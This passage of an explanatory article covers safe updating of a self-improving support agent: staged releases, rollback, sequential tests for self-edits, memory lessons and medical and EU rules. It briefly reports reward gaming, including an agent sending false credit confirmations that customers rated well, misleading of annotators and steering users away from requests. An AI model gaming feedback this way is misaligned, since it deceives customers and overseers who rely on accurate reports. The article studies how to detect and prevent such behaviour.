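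The support agent's software could block any message that confirms a credit unless the billing system has returned a confirmation. The agent then couldn't send a false confirmation, however much customers approved of such messages. Keeping the rule outside the reward matters because a penalty inside it competes with other signals. OpenAI's account describes a safeguard that lost influence when the company added new signals.

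A rule like this blocks one exploit but doesn't remove the incentive behind it. The agent could start discouraging customers from asking for credits, just as the filtered booking model discouraged travel. The developer should also track how often the agent offers credits, escalates cases or asks questions, and investigate sudden changes even when the reward is rising. Cursor caught the fall in edits through this kind of monitoring.

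#### Not optimising through the user's reaction

The most direct remedy is to stop training the agent to produce good reactions. Users' ratings and complaints can still help the developer find cases to check. If a customer writes that a credit never arrived, staff can check the billing record and label the case, and the agent learns from that label.

Labels from staff are harder to game than users' ratings, because the agent knows nothing about the person who will judge it and cannot adapt to their weaknesses. But the study of misled annotators shows that staff labels can still be gamed. They also cost more, and staff may not know what the customer wanted, so the developer loses some information by relying on them.

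The trade-off is worthwhile for a billing complaint because staff can check whether the bill is right. No comparable record exists for a conversation about whether to leave a partner, so the developer has to rely on audits, fixed limits, and an explicit decision about which kinds of influence the agent may have.

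## Releasing in stages, repeating the update and going back

Pre-release tests can miss faults and cannot show how customers will react to a new policy. The developer can limit the damage by moving customers to the new version gradually and keeping the old one ready. An agent that learns from its logs will also be updated many times, and a test that is safe for one update can fail over a series of them.

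### A staged release

Before the first stage, the developer should write down the main measure, the number of cases and the result that would end the release. Someone who makes these choices afterwards can nearly always find a measure that improved or a good week on which to stop. Suppose the support agent receives 1,000 disputed charges a month. The plan for the credit policy could be:

| Stage | Customers on the new version | Complaints | Main measure | Go back if |
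|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | None | 1,000 | Decisions the new version would make | It attempts a forbidden action |
| Small share | 10% | 3,100 | Cases that stay closed, with the next bill as a check | The 95% lower bound on the gain is below zero, or more bills are wrong |
| Steps | All, with a rising share of credits | Depends on the response | Success rate of credits at each share | The average falls by more than 0.02 |

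In shadow mode the new version receives every complaint and records its decision, but customers get only the old version's answer. The software has to stop the new version's tool calls from taking effect, or some customers would get two credits. The developer would see about 990 credits per 1,000 complaints, compared with 300 from the old version, and could work out the cost before paying it.

Shadow mode can also measure success if a checker can score an answer that nobody received. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test stored answers that replace a long chain of reasoning. The agent still reasons in full for the user while a checker scores the stored answer to the same question. In one example, the system began relying on the stored answer after 33 checks. The support agent's developer can't measure success this way, because customers can't react to a credit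 they never received.

In the second stage, 310 of the 3,100 complaints go to the new version. If the true gain is 0.069, the lower bound has about an 80% chance of being above zero. The sample also gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a given fault that affects 1% of customers. A 1% share would send the new version only ten complaints a month. An even split would need only 1,150 complaints in total, but it would raise the share of complaints that receive credits from 30% to 64.5%, enough to change the agent's reputation.

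### Sizing the steps when customers respond

Trials on individual customers miss most of the reaction to a policy, so the later steps should change the share of credits for whole regions. By the earlier formula, moving the share from 30% to c changes the average by (c − 0.30) · (0.10 − b·c), where b is the rate at which the credits' success rate falls as their share rises.

Before measuring b, the developer has to estimate the largest value it could plausibly have. Suppose they allow for b = 1, four times the true value of 0.25. The loss from raising credits by seven percentage points would then be at most 0.019, within the accepted loss of 0.02, while the loss from raising them by ten points could be 0.03. The small-share stage already raises credits by about seven points, so this developer should not take a larger step before measuring b.

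Small steps are safer, but it takes more data to measure their effects. At the true value of b, a seven-point rise in the share of complaints given credits lowers the credits' success rate by 0.0175. Detecting that at three standard errors takes about 12,500 credited cases at each share, or 76,000 complaints in all, compared with 36,000 for the ten-point step in the earlier experiment. At 1,000 complaints a month, collecting 76,000 would take more than six years. A company of this size should therefore keep credits near 37%, even though this gives up about nine tenths of the gain if customers do not respond at all.

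A company with 100,000 complaints a month would collect the data in weeks but still have to wait for customers to adjust. If customers complete 30% of the remaining adjustment each month, the developer sees 66% of their response after three months and 88% after six.

### Going back

To return quickly to the old version, the developer needs a complete copy of it, including both the model and the harness. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that changes one harness component at a time, runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, and stores each accepted edit with its evidence and the information needed to undo it. Undoing a single old edit is still risky. If the developer removes the third edit after releasing the fourth and fifth, nobody has tested the resulting combination, so restoring the last complete version that passed testing is safer. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists release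 to a small share of users and well-defined rollback among the open problems in research on self-changing harnesses.

Rollback restores the earlier software but doesn't immediately undo the update's effects on customers. Suppose the developer releases the credit policy to everyone and withdraws it after three months, when the credits' success rate has fallen to 0.587. On the first day back, the baseline's success rate averages 0.596 instead of 0.6295, because customers still expect credits. If they lose that expectation at 30% a month, about 113 more complaints than usual will reopen during the recovery. At 10% a month, about 340 more will. Rollback also doesn't recover credits already paid or trust already lost.

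The developer also needs a rule for when to reverse an update after its release is complete. Many memory systems keep a score that adds one for each success and subtracts one for each failure. Zhou and colleagues show that such counters react slowly to partial faults. If a stored answer normally fails 5% of the time but fails 25% of the time once the facts have changed, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. This weighting detected the change 5.7 times faster than equal weighting at the same rate of false alarms.

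For the support agent, the right weights are much closer to equal because even a healthy version fails often. If its success rate fell from 0.63 to 0.58, the best possible rule would need roughly 2,200 complaints, more than two months' worth, to detect the drop, assuming the developer accepts one false alarm per 100,000. Alarms for specific events, such as a confirmed credit that never reached the bill, go off much sooner.

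### Why a series of tests needs its own rules

In the earlier example, 20 independent 5% tests had a 64% chance of at least one wrong pass. Checking one test repeatedly also raises the chance of error. A developer who checks a standard two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will find a difference about 19% of the time when none exists.

Agents that edit themselves make this worse, because they often reuse one small set of test tasks for every edit and keep any edit that raises the score, a practice called greedy acceptance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured its effect on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed changes to their instructions. The same 40 problems tested every proposal, and 120 fresh problems then showed whether an accepted change had helped. When the models' answers varied at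 random and no real improvement was available, greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

### Testing by betting

An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the update brings no improvement. PACE builds one with a betting game. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. They start with a stake of 1 and bet half of the current stake on the new version in each remaining task. The stake grows by half when only the new version succeeds and shrinks by half when only the old one does. The developer accepts the update once the stake reaches 20.

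| Deciding task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version succeeded | New | New | New | Old | New | New | New | New | New | New | New |
| Stake | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

If the new version is no better, each bet is fair or worse, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only such bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. Because this limit covers the whole sequence of bets, the developer can check the total after every task and stop at any time without invalidating the test.

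If each bet risks half the stake, the stake tends to shrink unless the new version wins at least 63% of the deciding tasks. The support agent's developer can't give one customer both policies, but they can pair random customers and give each policy to one of them. The credit policy would win about 58% of the deciding pairs, so the stake would usually shrink and the developer would reject a better policy. If each bet risked 15% of the stake, the stake would reach 20 after about 560 pairs, or 1,120 complaints, which is close to the 1,150 that the fixed-size test needs with an even split.

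### Three rules for a series of updates

A test that allows continuous checking still has its own chance of error, and the developer has to decide how these chances add up over many updates. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement. Their name refers to Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data and divide a total error budget δ among the tests, for example by allowing the k-th test an error of

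δ / (k(k + 1))

These amounts never add up to more than δ. With δ = 0.05, the first candidate gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the twentieth 0.012%. In the betting game, the stake must reach 8,400 for the twentieth candidate, instead of 20. A stake grows exponentially when the update is good, so this takes only about three times as much evidence, or some 3,400 complaints for the credit policy. Failed tests also use up the budget, and restarting the count after a failure would void the guarantee.

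PACE allows a 5% error rate for each candidate but sets no limit for the series of candidates. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and argues that 5% per candidate is already far below the error rate of greedy acceptance.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a third rule, TRUST, which limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. An update is bad if it lowers the true score by at least a tolerance ε. The error allowed in each round rises with the number of updates already accepted. In the paper's settings of 30 rounds and a 30% limit, it starts at 1% and reaches 5% after four acceptances. A language model can raise or lower a round's allowance after reading the candidate and the history, and the guarantee holds even if the model's judgement is poor.

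| Rule | What it limits | Stake the 20th candidate needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Chance of any useless or harmful update in the whole series | 8,400 | Misses many small gains |
| PACE | Chance of a wrong acceptance for each candidate | 20 | Errors add up over the series |
| TRUST | Expected share of bad updates among those accepted | 100 with no acceptances so far, 20 after four | Tolerates losses smaller than ε |

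#### What the experiments found

Gao and colleagues compared the rules on three sets of tasks: questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), reading questions with arithmetic (DROP) and programming problems (APPS). Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, went through 30 rounds of harness edits with 200 validation examples, and each combination of model and task set ran five times. They checked on another 300 examples whether accepted edits had helped. The table averages the six combinations and counts any accepted edit without a gain as wrong.

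| Gate | Wrong share of accepted edits | Share of good edits accepted | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 |

TRUST made clearly fewer errors than greedy acceptance, but its advantage in final score was small, and greedy acceptance finished ahead in two of the six combinations. PACE made fewer wrong acceptances than TRUST but finished 2.4 points lower on average. The experiment had too few runs to settle whether TRUST or PACE is better.

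The guarantee is also much weaker than the figure of 2.78% suggests. Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.10, so the guarantee is only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lose ten points or more. Three updates that each lost nine points would not count toward that 30%. The proof also assumes that reusing validation tasks inflates a bad candidate's expected score difference by no more than 0.02, and they have no method for estimating that figure from data.

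The Statistical Gödel Machine did badly here partly because its tests accept only large gains. Even with all 200 validation examples and the first, most generous share of the error budget, a Hoeffding test accepts only a measured gain above 0.19. Wu and colleagues' experiments show a similar trade-off. They simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes to a numerical integration program. A quick check on eight tasks let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the series, while their rule let through none. Their rule also raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but needed about nine times as many evaluations as the quick check. An ordinary 5% limit per test also let through no useless or harmful changes, with slightly fewer evaluations than their rule.

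In a second simulation, the shared budget cut the proportion of series with any wrong acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, but the final results were worse because the rule rejected more good changes. Wu and colleagues also ran one real training loop on images. The first candidate raised accuracy by 11.9 points on fresh data and passed. The second looked 0.43 points better during development but showed no gain on 25,000 fresh draws and failed. Wu and colleagues no longer count several longer training runs from their earlier work as certified improvements.

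Wu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed budget and bounded evidence per test, the expected number of accepted updates over an unlimited series is finite, so the agent eventually stops changing. They still prefer to control errors over the whole series because restoring an old checkpoint doesn't recover the computing time already spent or the better search path the agent could have followed.

A limit per candidate is reasonable for wording and other changes that do little harm when they fail. A shared budget makes more sense for changes to tools that move money or release personal data. None of the three rules accounts for customers who change their behavior in response to the release, because all three compare versions on tasks that stay the same.

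#### Small losses that add up

A rule that tolerates a small loss in each update can allow a large loss over many updates. If the support agent's developer accepts a drop in success rate of up to 0.02 per update, ten updates could lower the rate by 0.20 without any of them failing its test. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research by Feng and colleagues, who studied this problem in medical prediction software and call it bio-creep. The remedy is to keep one old version frozen and test each new version against both it and the current one.

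### Lessons in memory and growing rule books

An agent that writes lessons into its memory makes an update every time. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that broad lessons often help with similar tasks but do harm in cases that only look similar. Their method writes each lesson as a hypothesis with a condition for using it, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check that effect. The agent applies the lesson temporarily and runs three sets of cases:

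1. Transfer cases, where the lesson should help.
2. Falsification cases, which look similar but where it might do harm.
3. Regression cases, which the agent already handles well.

The lesson enters memory only if it helps enough on the first set and does little enough harm on the other two. If it helps but fails in a separable group of cases, the system narrows the lesson's condition once and tests it again. If the support agent's lesson were "credit the customer when the same charge appears twice", the falsification cases would include customers who pay the same fee for two phone lines.

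In tests on websites, apps, simulated customer service and long-term memory, 3.6% of the lessons that entered memory were harmful. The basic rule compares measured averages with fixed thresholds, so a bad lesson can still pass if the test cases happen to favor it. The method also needs a reliable way to check the outcome. Billing records can be used to check for duplicate charges, but not whether an apology sounded sincere.

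A growing collection of lessons can also undermine learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that an agent that modifies itself can still count on learning from examples exactly when the set of rules it could reach through its own edits has limited capacity. Capacity is roughly how many arbitrary patterns a set of rules can fit. Learning here means that, with enough data, the agent will probably get close to the best rule available to it, whatever process produces the examples.

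One of their examples is a curve-fitting learner that may add a more flexible curve whenever that improves its score. Each addition looks useful, but without a cap the learner can eventually fit any noise in the data. Similarly, if the support agent wrote a special instruction for each of 1,000 past complaints, it would handle all of them perfectly without learning how to handle the next one.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it clearly improves results on separate validation data and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of training data. They call this rule Two-Gate, but it differs from Cai and colleagues' rule of the same name. The proofs by Wang and colleagues cover prediction from independent examples drawn from an unchanging source, so they don't apply to customers who respond to the agent. There is no standard way to measure a prompt's capacity,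 so a developer would need a rough substitute, such as a limit on the number of stored lessons per thousand cases.

### How often to update

The case for rare, large updates is mostly statistical. Suppose half of the support agent's 1,000 monthly complaints go to each version during a test. The table shows the smallest gain that a test would detect 80% of the time:

| Schedule | Complaints per test | 5% error for each test | 5% error shared over a year |
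|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.106 |
| Quarterly | 3,000 | 0.044 | 0.054 |
| Yearly | 12,000 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Monthly tests would miss even the credit policy's predicted gain about a quarter of the time, and more often with a shared budget. Rare updates also leave time for delayed outcomes, such as the next bill, to appear and for customers to adjust.

Zhou and colleagues show that evidence can also arrive too slowly to be useful. Suppose a stored answer must be right 95% of the time and the developer wants to rule out 75% accuracy with a 5% risk of error. This takes about 21 checked uses. If the question comes up ten times a month and the developer checks one use in ten, it takes about 21 months to establish that the answer can be trusted. An answer about billing terms that change every year would never reach that point. Cai and colleagues similarly find that, for harness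 edits, the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far reliable self-improvement can go.

Frequent small updates also have advantages. They use training data from the current version, which is one of Cursor's reasons for its short cycle. A small change is easier to test from logs and does less damage if it is wrong. Waiting also does harm, since delaying a gain of 0.069 by a year would leave about 830 more complaints unresolved.

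The developer can get much of the benefit of both extremes by releasing small changes often, within limits set in advance, and comparing the current version with a frozen one once or twice a year. If twelve edits each add 0.003, monthly tests would not detect any of them, but a yearly test would detect the total gain of 0.036, or a total loss of the same size. The developer would then use the monthly tests only to check for serious harm. This schedule suits the support agent better than either extreme, provided that the yearly comparison covers whole regions.

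### Keeping some old behaviour in use

Frequent updating also raises the question of which old behaviour to keep. The support agent, for example, remained stuck giving credits once its logs no longer contained explanations.

To collect the minimum of 100 explanations before each update, the agent must answer a share of complaints with an explanation, and that share is at least 100 divided by the number of complaints between updates. This is 10% for monthly updates, about 3% for quarterly ones and under 1% for yearly ones. If the two actions' success rates differ by 0.10, these shares lower the average success rate by about 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001, so more frequent updates need more exploration and lower the success rate more.

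Keeping 5% of customers on the old version would add about 35 explanations a month to the logs and give the developer the frozen version needed for the yearly comparison. But this group would supply only one escalation every two months, so the developer would have to vary escalations separately.

Keeping an old action makes sense when the action is harmless, its success could change and the developer has no other way to measure it. This doesn't justify keeping actions the developer knows to be wrong, such as falsely confirming credits, even if the log would contain little data about them after their removal.

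### What regulators ask

Medical regulators have dealt with systems that change after release for longer than most. In the US, a manufacturer normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission before making a significant change to a medical device. Congress added an exception in December 2022. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. It recommends that a plan contain:

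1. The planned changes.
2. The methods for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their effects.

The FDA published the first final version of its recommendations in December 2024 and, according to the National Law Review, the current one on 18 August 2025. The recommendations are not binding, but the legal exception is. The December 2024 text covers both changes made by people and changes software makes automatically, which it calls continuous learning. Test data must never have been used in training and should generally come from several other sites.

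The law also guards against small losses that add up. A manufacturer arguing that a new device is equivalent to an older one with such a plan must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Later updates to the older device therefore can't lower the standard.

The EU's AI Act addresses continued learning more directly. Recital 155 gives systems that continue to learn after release as one reason to require providers to monitor their systems, and says providers should have a way to report serious incidents to the authorities. Recitals explain a law and do not create duties by themselves. The Act's articles contain related requirements for high-risk systems, but these requirements do not apply yet. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later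 inputs. Article 43, like the American exception, does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

Article 15's wording fits a system that trains on its own biased decisions. It less clearly covers the case where customers dispute more charges because they have heard that credits are easy to get, since the agent's decisions may all be fair.

The support agent is not a medical device and probably not a high-risk system under the Act, so neither set of rules would bind its developer. The developer could still write the same kind of plan, which might allow the share of complaints that receive credits to vary between 30% and 37%, require every change to pass the staged release, and require a new review before widening that range or adding a tool.
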